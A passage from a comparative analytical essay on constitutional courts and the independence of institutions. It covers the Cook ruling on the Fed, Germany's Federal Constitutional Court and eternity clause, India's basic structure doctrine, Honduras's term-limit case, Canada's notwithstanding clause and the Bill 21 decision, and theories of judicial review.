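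Justice Brett Kavanaugh replied that silence would have been dangerous. After the FTC ruling, people would have wondered whether the president could fire several governors at once, and even temporary doubt might have caused economic turmoil. This is a sensible reason to settle the matter quickly, but a weaker defence of the exception, because the majority had given little weight to the disruption its other ruling would cause. Thomas and Barrett seem to have the better historical argument, at least on the Fed's regulatory powers. The majority's case is stronger on interest rates, where the early banks and the Fed shared a purpose even though they worked very differently.

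### What the Court left open

Roberts did not define "cause". Cook had argued that it covered only poor performance in office or ineligibility for the post, but he rejected that as too strict. He required a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The main question is whether the charge shows that she is unfit or merely helps the president replace her with someone "more congenial". He reasoned that if any past mistake could serve as a pretext, a governor would have that in mind when she voted. Judges must therefore assess a president's motives while showing him some deference, and nobody yet knows how they will do this.

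The facts of Cook's case are also unsettled. According to Thomas, Cook took a $203,000 mortgage on a house in Michigan in June 2021 and a $540,000 mortgage on a property in Georgia two weeks later, and agreed in each to make the property her main home for a year. Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026) reports her lawyers' reply that she properly declared the Michigan house as her principal residence and described the Georgia property as a vacation home during her application. The justices did not have the mortgage documents. Even if she committed fraud, a court would have to decide whether conduct before she joined the Fed is sufficient cause for removing her.

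The last uncertainty is which powers the Fed can have. In a footnote, Roberts upheld the Fed with its existing powers but declined to say that Congress could add regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Barrett asked whether all the existing powers were close enough to monetary policy, or whether the Court was excusing them because they were already there. For example, the board regulates the fees on debit-card payments and can ban individuals from working in banks. Congress would now take a legal risk if it gave the Fed another task of this sort, and that risk may limit the Fed's role more than Tucker's advice to keep it narrow.

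### A second attempt to remove Cook

The Fed has not done what Trump wanted on interest rates. Warsh took over from Jerome Powell in May 2026, but the rate-setting committee raised rates in September. The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry* reported that Cook has always voted with the committee's majority. It also quoted Krishna Guha, an analyst at the investment firm Evercore ISI, who thought Trump believed a hostile board had constrained Warsh. If Trump does believe this, another vacancy would matter a good deal to him.

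Investors' reactions are hard to interpret. When Trump announced the dismissal in August 2025, long-term bond yields rose slightly relative to short-term ones, as they would if investors expected more inflation later, but share prices stayed near record highs. Investors may have thought the Fed's independence mattered little, or they may have expected the courts to protect it.

The ruling allowed Trump to try again if he followed the proper steps. In August 2026 the White House told Cook in a letter that he was considering dismissing her. In September District Judge Jia Cobb gave both sides until 6 November to propose how the lawsuit should proceed. On 7 October Trump set up a "committee of inquiry". President Taft had once used a panel of that name for a similar purpose, and Roberts had mentioned it in *Cook*. All three members of Trump's committee hold posts in the administration. One is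 Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser.

The White House planned a closed hearing for early November, just after the congressional elections, and later moved it to 14 December. Cook's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, objected that Hassett had prejudged the matter in public comments. He also objected that Cook had to hand over her documents at once but would see the government's only seven days before the hearing, according to CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*. On 17 November he released a letter saying that Cook would not take part. The administration had already warned that the committee might draw adverse conclusions from her absence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). When a journalist asked Warsh whether he or the Fed would be involved in the hearing, he answered,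 "not to my knowledge."

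## Germany's Federal Constitutional Court and its unamendable principles

In Germany, only the Federal Constitutional Court, a specialised court in Karlsruhe, can strike down an act of the federal parliament. In the United States, any judge may refuse to apply a statute that violates the constitution, and the justices who ruled on the Fed also hear appeals about taxes, patents and police searches. Some of the principles the German court enforces cannot be amended, so in that respect its mandate is even harder to repeal than the ECB's.

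### Kelsen's specialised court

The court's design comes from the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who helped draft Austria's 1920 constitution. In *Constitutional Courts*, the political scientist Alec Stone Sweet (2012) describes how such courts differ from the US Supreme Court. Only the constitutional court may annul statutes. It answers constitutional questions referred by politicians, other courts or individuals, and does not decide ordinary lawsuits. It is separate from parliament, the government and the rest of the judiciary. It can usually also review a law in the abstract, before anyone has applied it, whereas American judges must wait for a real dispute.

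The Parliamentary Council's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949), which is the country's constitution, allows the federal government, any state government or a quarter of the members of the Bundestag (the lower house) to ask the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe for an abstract review, which examines a law outside any particular case. An ordinary judge whose case depends on a statute he considers unconstitutional must suspend the case and refer the question to the court.

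Kelsen admitted that annulling a statute is a kind of lawmaking. But he thought a court could remain a "negative legislator", which only removes laws that break the constitution's rules, such as those on legislative procedure or the powers of the states. He argued against letting it enforce rights because he considered them so open-ended that the judges would become supreme legislators. Germany's founders, writing just after Nazi rule, made rights directly binding on the legislature. Stone Sweet thinks that events proved Kelsen correct and that people now politely ignore his warning.

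A court that enforces human dignity and equality lacks the narrow, measurable task that Majone and Tucker ask for. Tucker also argues that judges should be independent so that individual cases are decided fairly, but this argument covers only part of the court's work, because a ruling that annuls a statute changes the law for everyone.

### How the court gained its authority

Parliament passed the court's founding statute in March 1951, and the court opened that September (Schiffers 1984, *Grundlegung der Verfassungsgerichtsbarkeit*). The court had extensive powers but was in a weak position. *Resilience lite* (Böckenförde 2024) notes that it began under the authority of the justice ministry, so it depended administratively on a government whose laws it was supposed to review.

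Gerhard Leibholz, one of the court's first judges, wrote a report for his colleagues arguing that the court was a judicial body but also ranked equally with the other supreme organs of the state. In June 1952 the court sent those organs a memorandum based on his report, in which it claimed the rank of a constitutional organ and demanded its own budget and an end to ministerial supervision. Leibholz acknowledged that the court's work was political, and called politics the very material of constitutional law.

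The justice minister, Thomas Dehler, rejected the claim, and by the end of the year he was also attacking the court over its handling of a treaty on West German rearmament. *War das KPD-Verbot verfassungswidrig?* (2017) describes a massive conflict between the government and the court. The government pressed for a hearing in its case to ban the Communist Party, but the court's president, Hermann Höpker Aschoff, delayed it at every opportunity. The hearing went ahead only after he died in 1954 and a successor closer to the government took over. The judges did, however, win the dispute over their status. The court had its own budget by 1953, and Chancellor Adenauer left Dehler out of his next cabinet.

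The *Lüth* judgment of January 1958 greatly extended the court's reach. In 1950 Erich Lüth, a Hamburg official, had called for a boycott of a new film by Veit Harlan, who had directed the antisemitic propaganda film *Jud Süß* under the Nazis. The film companies sued, and a Hamburg court ordered Lüth to stop, under a civil-law rule against deliberately harming others in an immoral way. The Constitutional Court reversed the order. It held that basic rights protect citizens against the state and also express values that judges must respect when they apply private law. In *Recht im Kalten Krieg*, Gehrig calls the judgment groundbreaking for political free speech. The judgment also meant that a dispute between a landlord and a tenant, or an employer and a worker, could raise a constitutional question.

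Such disputes reach the court through the constitutional complaint. Anyone, German or not, who believes a public authority has violated their basic rights may file one, normally after going through the other courts. Filing is free and does not require a lawyer. People file roughly 5,000 complaints a year, and only about 2 per cent succeed. Even so, the procedure gives ordinary people a reason to value the court that a central bank or competition authority cannot easily offer.

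The court publishes detailed reasons, and since the end of 1970 judges who disagree have been able to publish signed dissents. With these practices, the court meets the duty to give reasons that Majone describes better than most regulators do. Stone Sweet adds that politicians strengthen constitutional courts by using them. Parties that complain about a court's influence while in government send it laws to review when in opposition.

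### Choosing the judges

The court has two panels, called senates, of eight judges each. The Bundestag elects half of each senate, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, elects the other half. Judges serve a single twelve-year term, or until they reach 68 if that comes first. Until 1970 most of them served eight years and could be re-elected, which gave them a reason to please the politicians who would vote on it.

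A candidate needs two-thirds of the votes cast, so a government almost always needs support from the opposition. In practice the parties share out the seats. Böckenförde explains that each party nominates candidates for particular seats and the others vote for them, with very few exceptions in seventy years. Judges therefore often have a party's backing, but the party must choose someone its rivals can tolerate. Stone Sweet thinks such rules make a polarised court less likely. In the United States, by contrast, a bare majority of the Senate can confirm a justice for life.

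The drawback is that the parties make these deals in private and can exclude others. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) has been the second-largest group in the Bundestag since 2025, but it has no seat on the court to fill. According to Böckenförde, the established parties fear that its nominees would undermine the court from within.

In July 2025 the bargain broke down. The Bundestag had three judges to elect, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz's coalition of Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and Social Democrats (SPD) held 328 of its 630 seats, far short of two-thirds. A Bundestag committee had approved all three nominees, according to *Germany* (2025), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW. One was the SPD's candidate, the law professor Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf. Reuters' *German parliament appoints three new judges to Constitutional Court* (2025) describes a sustained right-wing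 media campaign against her. At the last minute it emerged that more than twenty CDU members would not support her, mainly because of her liberal position on abortion. Parliament removed the vote from its agenda, as DW's *Germany fills Constitutional Court positions* (2025) reported, and the SPD accused its partner of breaking their agreement.

Brosius-Gersdorf withdrew in August. The SPD replaced her with Sigrid Emmenegger, a federal administrative judge, and on 25 September the Bundestag elected Emmenegger and the two other candidates. The AfD had signalled support for one of them, Günter Spinner. osna.fm's *German Parliament Elects Three New Constitutional Court Judges* noted that he received only slightly more votes than the coalition and the Greens had combined. Because the ballot was secret, nobody knows whether he needed the AfD's votes.

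The two-thirds rule arguably worked properly here, because a divisive candidate failed and a less divisive one replaced her. But the rule depends on party leaders being able to deliver the votes they promise. If a few dozen members can overturn a deal after the committee has approved it, the next deal will be harder to make.

### What no majority may amend

An amendment to the Basic Law needs two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat. Article 79(3), the eternity clause, bars even these majorities from abolishing the division of the country into states, ending the states' basic role in legislation, or altering the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 makes human dignity inviolable and binds all public authority to respect basic rights. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic, social and federal state in which all state authority comes from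 the people and the law binds those who govern. The clause does not list the other basic rights, such as free speech and property, so parliament can restrict them by amendment as long as it leaves these principles intact.

The Parliamentary Council, an assembly of 65 delegates chosen by the West German state parliaments in 1948, wrote the clause. Most lawyers had thought that a two-thirds majority could change anything in the Weimar constitution of 1919. In March 1933 the Reichstag used such a majority to pass the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. The Communist deputies were under arrest or in hiding, and stormtroopers surrounded the rest. The Council wanted to ensure that no future dictatorship could claim to have come about legally. The clause cannot stop people who are willing to ignore the law, and Böckenförde warns that no legal rule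 can hold off a determined majority indefinitely.

The court has interpreted the clause narrowly and has never struck down an amendment. The leading case, from December 1970, concerned an amendment that allowed the state to monitor people's mail and telephone calls without ever telling them, and allowed a body appointed by parliament to review the surveillance instead of the courts. Five judges upheld it, reasoning that the clause exists to prevent the abolition of the constitutional order by legal means and should not stop legislators from modifying even basic principles for good reasons. Three judges dissented, partly because they thought a country could also lose its principles gradually. In later cases the court upheld amendments that restricted the right to asylum and allowed the police to bug private homes, though it struck down much of the statute implementing the bugging amendment.

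This restraint is sensible, because when judges annul an amendment, elected politicians have no ordinary way to respond. Courts in some other countries have been much more willing to annul amendments.

The German court has been less restrained about European integration. In its Lisbon judgment of 2009, the Federal Constitutional Court let voters challenge an EU treaty by arguing that their right to vote would lose its meaning if the Bundestag gave away too many powers. Opponents of the ECB's bond purchases later used the same argument. The court approved the Lisbon treaty, but held that Article 79(3) limits how much power Germany can transfer. Schönberger (2009), in *Lisbon in Karlsruhe*, complained that probably no other judgment of the court had reasoning so much at odds with its result. The reasoning still matters because governments can see from it what they may not agree to in future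 treaties. Article 79(3) therefore has more effect than the court's record of never annulling an amendment suggests.

Even these principles can be lawfully replaced by the people, though not by parliament. Under Article 146, the Basic Law ceases to apply when a constitution "freely adopted by the German people" takes effect. The founders regarded the Basic Law as provisional while Germany was divided, and parliament kept a revised version of the article after reunification in 1990. In the Lisbon judgment, the court described the article as confirming a right that predates the constitution, and held that only the people, acting as makers of a constitution, could dissolve the German state into a European one. The article does not specify a procedure for adopting a new constitution, and the court left open whether one would have to respect human dignity.

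### A trustee with no one above it

Stone Sweet uses the zone of discretion, the powers given to a delegate minus the means of controlling it, to explain why constitutional courts become so powerful. Suppose left-wing parties negotiating a constitution want social rights, and right-wing parties want strong property rights. They list both without ranking them and leave a court to settle the conflicts. The vague text makes agreement possible, but it also gives the court a lot of power that nobody has openly discussed.

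Little then offsets this power. A constitutional court has no standing principal to correct it, because the people who negotiated the constitution have no authority over that document once it is in force. Stone Sweet therefore calls these courts trustees that act in the name of a fiction, the sovereign people. The harder the constitution is to amend, the more the court's interpretation decides what it means. *Constitutional Rigidity and Judicial Independence* similarly argues that judges strike down laws more freely when they need not fear an override.

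The German court's discretion depends on which article it applies. In 2007 it ruled that job centres run jointly by the federal employment agency and local authorities violated the constitutional division of responsibilities. The political parties wanted to keep the centres, so in 2010 they added Article 91e to the Basic Law to expressly allow them. Parliament has amended the Basic Law more than sixty times, so overriding a ruling this way is realistic.

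In 1975 the court relied on the right to life together with human dignity to strike down a law that allowed abortion in the first twelve weeks. Parliament could amend the right to life, but not the principle of dignity. The court softened its position in 1993, when it accepted that early abortions after counselling could go unpunished, though they remained unlawful. A further change would probably have to come from the judges again. Politicians have more reason to fight over who sits on a court when they cannot override its decisions, which helps explain why a nominee's views on abortion could stop an election to the court in 2025.

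### Protecting the court from a simple majority

For decades, the court's own structure had much weaker protection than the principles it guarded. Ordinary law set the number of judges, their terms and even the binding force of their rulings. In 2012 Stone Sweet ranked the constitutional courts of Poland and Hungary among the most effective in the world, and governments in both countries then brought them under political control. In 2019 the journalist Maximilian Steinbeis imagined how a German chancellor could do the same. Hamenstädt's *Strengthening the Resilience of the German Federal Constitutional Court* retells his story, in which a new government uses its simple majority to create a third senate and assigns it all cases against the government.

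On 19 December 2024 the Bundestag voted by 600 to 69 to amend the Basic Law, and the Bundesrat agreed the next day. The amendment wrote into the constitution the court's two senates of eight judges, their single twelve-year term and retirement age, the court's independence and the binding force of its decisions, so only another two-thirds majority in both chambers can change them. It also allowed parliament to provide a way around deadlock by ordinary law, which parliament has done. If one chamber has not elected a judge within three months of receiving the court's own suggestions, the other chamber may do so, also by two-thirds.

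Supporters deliberately timed the reform to pass before the election due in February 2025, in which hostile parties might win enough seats to block an amendment. In the new Bundestag, the AfD and the Left together have more than a third of the seats (Noerr, *Federal Constitutional Court dismisses summary motions against resolution by 20th Bundestag*, 2025). Brussels Signal (2024) criticized the reform as an attempt by establishment parties to stop populists from using their expected electoral gains.

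This objection is weak for the court's size and terms, which were decades old and bind whichever party governs. It is stronger against the deadlock rule, which takes a veto away from a large minority in the Bundestag and moves the choice to the Bundesrat, where that minority may have little influence. Hamenstädt notes that the rule also departs from the equal role of the two chambers. In 2025 the Bundestag filled its vacancies without the Bundesrat having to step in.

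Böckenförde criticises the reform for doing too little. It left the two-thirds rule for electing judges in ordinary law. The main reason, as the former constitutional judge Michael Eichberger explained, was that if the rule were in the constitution, a minority of just over a third could block every election and the amendment needed to end the blockade. But he considered this worry conclusive only if there was no way around a deadlock, and parliament was creating a way around it. State justice ministers had also proposed that changes to the court's statute should need the Bundesrat's consent. Böckenförde attributes the rejection of this proposal to federal politicians' reluctance to give the states more power.

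A simple majority in the Bundestag could therefore still lower the threshold and elect judges of its own choice, though only gradually. The Bundestag fills eight of the sixteen seats, and because judges serve twelve-year terms, one of those eight becomes vacant about every eighteen months. A four-year parliament would normally fill two or three. The Bundestag elects four of the eight judges in each senate, and for a party that kept its majority for several terms, those four could be enough, because a senate that divides four to four cannot declare a law unconstitutional.

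## India and Canada: who has the last word on the constitution

Unlike Germany's Basic Law, India's constitution, in force since 1950, does not list principles that no majority may amend. Parliament can amend it by a two-thirds vote in each house, with the consent of half the states for some subjects. But in 1973 India's Supreme Court decided that parts of the constitution were permanent. Canada did almost the reverse in 1982, when it gave judges a charter of rights to enforce but let legislatures set most of those rights aside for five years at a time.

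### The monastery's land

After independence, Indian governments wanted to break up large landholdings, and landowners resisted in court by citing the constitutional right to property. Parliament responded in 1951 by amending the constitution to create the Ninth Schedule, a list of statutes that no court could strike down for violating fundamental rights. The Supreme Court accepted this until 1967, when it held in *Golak Nath*, by six votes to five, that Parliament could not restrict fundamental rights even by amendment. In 1970 it also ruled against two of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's main policies, the nationalisation of banks and the abolition of payments to former princes.

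Gandhi won a landslide in 1971, and her majority amended the constitution again. One amendment declared that Parliament could change any part of the constitution. Another protected certain laws meant to redistribute wealth and barred courts from examining whether a law had that purpose. A third added two Kerala land reform laws to the Ninth Schedule. Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala that stood to lose land, was already challenging the state's reforms. His case became the test of all three amendments.

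Thirteen judges heard 68 days of argument in *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973) and wrote eleven opinions. Six judges thought the power to amend had implied limits that protected fundamental rights, and six thought it had none. Justice Hans Raj Khanna, whose position fell between theirs, argued that Parliament could amend any article, including those on rights, but that something of the old constitution had to survive, so Parliament could not replace it with a different one. His vote produced a seven-to-six majority for the rule that no amendment may destroy the constitution's "basic structure".

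The idea came partly from Germany. Dietrich Conrad, a German scholar who knew Article 79(3) well, asked in a 1965 lecture in India whether a two-thirds majority could lawfully bring back the Mughal emperors. The German clause lists the principles it protects, but the Indian judges had to supply their own. Chief Justice S. M. Sikri listed the supremacy of the constitution, republican and democratic government, secularism, the separation of powers and federalism. His colleagues gave different lists, and later judges have added to them. Khanna said the right to property was not part of the basic structure, so the landowners gained little. The Court upheld most of the amendments and struck down only the provision that kept judges from examining a law's purpose.

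The government retaliated almost at once by making A. N. Ray, one of the dissenters, chief justice. It passed over three judges who were senior to him and had voted with the majority, and all three resigned.

### How the Emergency changed opinion

Many Indians on the left saw the new doctrine as a way for judges to obstruct an elected government's social reforms, but the Emergency of 1975–77 greatly changed the doctrine's reputation.

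In June 1975 a court in Allahabad annulled Gandhi's election to Parliament because she had broken election law. Within two weeks her government declared a national emergency, censored the press and began jailing opponents, eventually more than 100,000 people. In August Parliament passed an amendment that barred courts from hearing disputes over a prime minister's election and declared the Allahabad judgment void. Four of the five Supreme Court judges who heard Gandhi's case that autumn had rejected the basic structure doctrine in 1973, but the Court now used it to strike down the provision protecting her. She still kept her seat, because Parliament had also changed the election law retroactively.

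Ray then assembled thirteen judges to reconsider the 1973 decision, but dissolved the bench after two days. In 1976 Parliament passed an amendment barring courts from questioning any constitutional amendment. Gandhi lost the election of March 1977, and the Court struck this provision down in *Minerva Mills* (1980). Chief Justice Y. V. Chandrachud, another of the 1973 dissenters, wrote that Parliament could not use its limited power to amend the constitution to make that power unlimited.

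By then the doctrine looked like a defence of elections, and it had not stopped Parliament from removing property from the list of fundamental rights in 1978. The Court's other work during the Emergency was much less impressive. In April 1976 it held by four to one that detainees could not ask a judge to release them, even if their detention was unlawful. Khanna dissented, and the government later passed him over for chief justice. The basic structure doctrine blocked one attempt to put the prime minister above the law, but voters ended the Emergency government in an election that Gandhi chose to call.

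### Judges who choose judges

India's constitution requires the government to consult the chief justice when it appoints senior judges. In 1993 the Supreme Court interpreted "consult" to mean that the judges' opinion prevails. The collegium, which since 1998 has consisted of the chief justice and the four next most senior judges, selects new Supreme Court judges. The government can ask the collegium to reconsider a name, but must accept it if the collegium repeats it.

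In 2014 Parliament amended the constitution to replace the collegium with a commission of six: the chief justice, the next two most senior judges, the law minister and two "eminent persons". The prime minister, the chief justice and the leader of the opposition would choose the last two. Nobody in either house voted against the amendment, and more than half the states ratified it.

In October 2015, India's Supreme Court voted four to one to strike down the constitutional amendment creating a judicial appointments commission. The majority reasoned that judicial independence is part of the constitution's basic structure and that judges cannot be independent unless they have the decisive say in appointments. Under the accompanying statute, any two members of the commission could block a candidate, so the minister and one outsider could defeat all three judges. The majority also pointed out that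 the government is the largest litigant in the courts.

Justice Jasti Chelameswar, who dissented, accepted that independence was a basic feature but denied that it required judges to control appointments. Germany's example supports his view, since politicians elect all sixteen members of its constitutional court and few people doubt the court's independence. But German politicians need a two-thirds majority to elect a judge, and India's judges could remember what its governments did to the three judges in 1973 and to Khanna in 1977. Their fear of political control was reasonable, but it is harder to accept that the only safe arrangement was the one the judges had created for themselves, under a constitution that mentions only consultation. The majority admitted that the collegium had faults and asked the public to suggest improvements.

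Arun Jaitley, the finance minister, objected that Indian democracy could not be a "tyranny of the unelected". But Parliament could not lawfully overrule the judgment, because the court would have had the same objection to another amendment. Governments have instead influenced appointments by delaying them, which is far less visible than an amendment.

### Roznai's defence of limits on amendment

The Israeli constitutional lawyer Yaniv Roznai gave the fullest defence of judicial review of amendments in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017). He starts from the French revolutionary writer Emmanuel Sieyès's distinction between the people's power to create a constitution and the powers a constitution creates.

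Parliament's power to amend the constitution is unusual because it can change the document that grants it. Roznai argues that it is still a delegated power, since Parliament has it only because the constitution grants it, and that a delegate must stay within the purpose of the delegation. He compares the amending body to a trustee, much as Majone does with regulators. The people entrusted it with maintaining their constitution, so it may alter the constitution but may not destroy and replace it. This is close to Khanna's argument, but Roznai's rests on the source of the power rather than the meaning of "amend", so the limits exist even if the text doesn't state them.

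The people remain free to adopt a new constitution, as Article 146 of Germany's Basic Law allows. Roznai therefore treats the limits on amendment as a matter of degree. An amendment that needs wide public deliberation and a referendum is closer to an act of the people, so courts should scrutinise it less strictly than one that an ordinary party majority can pass in a few days.

Roznai's theory persuasively explains why a legislature should not be able to abolish elections by amending the constitution. It is weaker on who should enforce that limit. The court's power is also delegated, so if a delegate must not enlarge its own mandate, the rule should apply to judges who discover new permanent principles. He can reply that somebody must enforce a limit on Parliament and that Parliament would be a poor judge in its own case, but the Indian judges were also judging their own case in 2015.

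This theory's appeal to the people is also partly a fiction. Provincial legislators chose most of the assembly that wrote India's constitution, and only a minority of adults had been able to vote for those legislators. Every Parliament since 1952 has rested on universal suffrage. It is odd to invoke the people to protect the assembly's work from a more democratic Parliament, although Indians have arguably made the constitution their own by living under it since.

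### A permanent rule in Honduras

The 1982 constitution of Honduras barred anyone who had been president from holding the office again. It made this rule unamendable and removed from office any official who proposed changing it. In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya planned a vote on calling a constitutional assembly. His opponents said the plan was a scheme to stay in power, and the army deposed him and flew him to Costa Rica.

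Six years later, in April 2015, the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court removed the ban without any amendment by declaring it inapplicable, ruling that it violated freedom of expression and the right to take part in politics. Congress had dismissed and replaced four of the chamber's five judges one night in December 2012, when Juan Orlando Hernández was president of Congress. By 2015 he was the country's president, and the ruling allowed him to run for a second term, which he won in a disputed election in 2017.

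The chamber reasonably objected to the penalty for proposing a change, because the penalty restricted speech. It could have struck down the penalty and kept the term limit. The case for a human right to re-election was much weaker, and in 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised that no right to indefinite re-election exists.

David Landau, Rosalind Dixon and Roznai examined the Honduran case in *From an Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendment to an Unconstitutional Constitution?* (2019). The Indian doctrine lets judges protect the original constitution from later changes, whereas the Honduran judges set aside part of the original constitution. No majority could lawfully amend the one-term limit on presidents, but in practice changing the members of a five-judge panel was enough to remove it. Making the limit unamendable may even have made the panel a more attractive target,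 because a president who wanted a second term had no lawful route through Congress.

### Canada's section 33

Canada adopted its Charter of Rights and Freedoms in 1982, when Britain handed over the power to amend Canada's constitution. Several provincial premiers feared that the Charter would give judges too much power. Section 33, the "notwithstanding clause", was the compromise that won most of them over, though Quebec never agreed to the settlement.

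Canada's notwithstanding clause allows the federal Parliament or a provincial legislature to declare in a statute that the statute will operate despite certain Charter rights. The declaration needs only a simple majority. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Notwithstanding Clause* (2019) lists these rights as the fundamental freedoms in section 2 (including religion and expression), the legal rights in sections 7 to 14, and equality in section 15. The clause does not apply to the right to vote and stand for election or the right to schooling in a minority language, and it has no effect on rulings about the division of powers between Ottawa and the provinces.

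A declaration lapses after five years, but the legislature can re-enact it for another five years each time (Billingsley 2002, *Section 33*). Canadian legislatures may not normally sit for more than five years, so voters get a chance to replace the members before the legislature decides on renewal.

A legislature does not have to justify its use of the notwithstanding clause. In *Ford v. Quebec* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the clause imposes only a requirement of form. According to Justice Canada's *Section 33*, this means that legislators need not identify which parts of the statute might violate rights. They can also invoke the clause before a court has ruled. Between 1982 and 1985, Quebec's legislature attached it to every law it passed, in protest at the constitutional settlement.

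*Ford* also shows the expiry rule working well. The Court struck down a Quebec law that required commercial signs to be in French only, and the province used section 33 to restore the ban on other languages. After five years, as the legal magazine LawNow recounts, Quebec did not renew the override. It instead required only that French be predominant, which the Court had indicated in 1988 would be acceptable.

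Legislatures used the clause only a handful of times over the next three decades, but that changed in 2018, according to *SCC rules Quebec's Bill 21 is valid, legislatures face few limits* (Mach, 2026). Ontario used it in 2021 to protect limits on political advertising by outside groups, and in 2022 to stop education workers from striking. The 2022 law provoked so much anger that the province repealed it within weeks. In 2023 Saskatchewan used the clause to protect a rule requiring schools to get parents' consent before using a new name or pronoun for a child under 16.

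Alberta's government used the clause twice in late 2025, in October to order about 51,000 striking teachers back to work and in December to protect three laws on transgender people. The New Indian Express' *Canada's top court largely upholds Quebec's secularism law* reports that these laws include a ban on transgender girls in female sports and restrictions on hormone therapy for people under 16. A judge had temporarily blocked the treatment restrictions in June, but no court had reached a final decision on them. The federal Parliament has never used the clause, and Prime Minister Mark Carney said after the Bill 21 ruling that his government would not, according to Global News' *‘Oil on the fire’*.

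### The ruling on Quebec's Bill 21

The most important test of section 33 came from Bill 21, a 2019 Quebec law. It bars teachers, police officers, government lawyers and some other public officials from wearing religious symbols at work, and requires certain officials to keep their faces uncovered. Quebec invoked section 33 when it passed the law and did so again in 2024. Teachers, religious groups, civil-liberties organisations and the English Montreal School Board challenged the law.

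The Supreme Court of Canada upheld most of it on 27 November 2026. Seven judges wrote four sets of reasons totalling more than 500 pages. Torys' *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the clearest count of the votes.

| Question | Answer | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Did Quebec invoke section 33 validly? | Yes | 7–0 |
| Does section 33 have limits beyond its text? | Undecided | 3 yes, 3 no, 1 left it open |
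| May a court declare that a protected law violates rights? | Yes | 4–3 |
| Should the Court make such a declaration here? | No | 4–3 |
| Does the Charter's guarantee of sex equality block the override? | No | 4–3 |
| May Quebec ban face coverings for members of its legislature? | No | 7–0 |

Chief Justice Richard Wagner and two colleagues held that the decision to use the clause belongs to legislatures. A legislature needs neither an important objective nor an earlier court ruling to use it, according to CBA National's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s secularism law* (2026). Three other judges thought that the clause had some substantive limits and could not permanently impair or extinguish a right. Their view closely resembles India's doctrine, since they would protect something from legislators that the text does not expressly protect. Justice Sheilah Martin did not decide the point, so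 a later case could still recognise such limits, although *Dark Magic, and Its Unmasking* (2026), a post on the legal blog Double Aspect, counts a narrow majority against them.

Even with an override, judges decide where it stops, as the dispute over sex equality shows. They disagreed about section 28, which guarantees Charter rights equally to men and women "notwithstanding anything in this Charter". Three judges thought this prevented the override, because the law falls mainly on Muslim women who wear headscarves. The majority said section 28 guides how other rights are read but cannot invalidate a law by itself. Macfarlane (2026), in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, objects that an early draft expressly made section 28 subject to section 33, the override, and that the drafters removed those words after women's organisations lobbied against them. This is strong evidence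 for the three dissenting judges. Wagner answered that nothing showed an intention to rank sex discrimination above other kinds, but that does not explain why the drafters made the change.

On the face-covering rule, all seven judges relied on the right to sit in a legislature, which section 33 does not reach.

Courts' power to make declarations is less secure than the vote suggests. Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, notes that three of the four judges who supported it would have struck down parts of the law on other grounds, so only Justice Nicholas Kasirer had to decide the question. Martin found a breach of section 28 and would have issued a declaration only if she had not, so her deciding vote meant that the Court made none. She left the Court three days later. Nine judges will hear an appeal about Saskatchewan's pronoun law in March 2027, and three of them have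 not given their views on declarations.

Bill 21 comes up for renewal in 2029. The challengers have turned to politics. The school board's chair, Joe Ortona, promised to keep raising the law at every provincial election, according to CityNews' *Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec’s secularism law* (2026). The Parti Québécois, which won the election weeks before the ruling, has promised to extend the restrictions.

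### The argument over judicial review

In *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962), the American law professor Alexander Bickel gave the main objection to judicial review its usual name, the countermajoritarian difficulty. He argued that a court that strikes down a statute overrules representatives elected by living people. Courts say they are enforcing the will of the people as expressed in the constitution, but Bickel replied that those people are long dead. He wanted to keep judicial review because he thought courts were better placed than legislatures to think about lasting principles, but he wanted judges to use it sparingly, and often to avoid or postpone a constitutional decision while public debate continued.

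Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher from New Zealand, went further in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006). His argument applies to a society with a properly elected legislature, independent courts and a general commitment to rights, whose members disagree in good faith about what those rights require. Reasonable people disagree about abortion and religious dress, for instance, and a constitution's brief phrases do not settle these disputes. The society needs a procedure for deciding, but it cannot choose one by asking which gives the right answer, because its members disagree about what the right answer is.

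Waldron thinks an elected legislature has the better claim because it comes nearest to giving every citizen an equal say. Judges also settle their disagreements by majority vote, and the only difference is how many people can vote. India's Supreme Court, for example, adopted the basic structure doctrine by seven votes to six. Waldron also doubts that courts reason better about rights, because judges have to fit their reasons to texts and precedents, whereas legislators can discuss the moral question directly. He thinks the British parliamentary debates on abortion in the 1960s dealt with the question more fully than the American Supreme Court did in *Roe v. Wade*.

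John Hart Ely had offered a way around the difficulty in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He agreed that judges should not impose their own values, but argued that they may protect the democratic process, as a referee enforces the rules without choosing the winner. He thought courts should step in when those in power block political change, for example by restricting votes or criticism. He also thought courts should protect minorities whom prejudice keeps from forming the alliances through which other groups win their share of votes. But people also disagree about what makes a process fair. A court deciding whether limits on campaign spending protect an election or distort it, for example, would have to make a judgment about values.

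Ronald Dworkin rejected the premise that majority rule is democratic in itself. In *Freedom's Law* (1996) he argued that a majority has a right to govern only if the community treats all its members with equal concern and respect. If a law denies some of them that status, a court that strikes it down does not harm democracy, because the majority had no authority to pass it. Dworkin accepted that a court can get this wrong and harm democracy, but he thought a legislature's mistake would do the same damage. He would choose whichever institution is more likely to get such questions right in a given country. Waldron replies that people also disagree about the conditions for majority rule, and that it matters who decides even when they decide correctly, since a wise dictator who restored fair elections would still have acted undemocratically.

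### What section 33 answers

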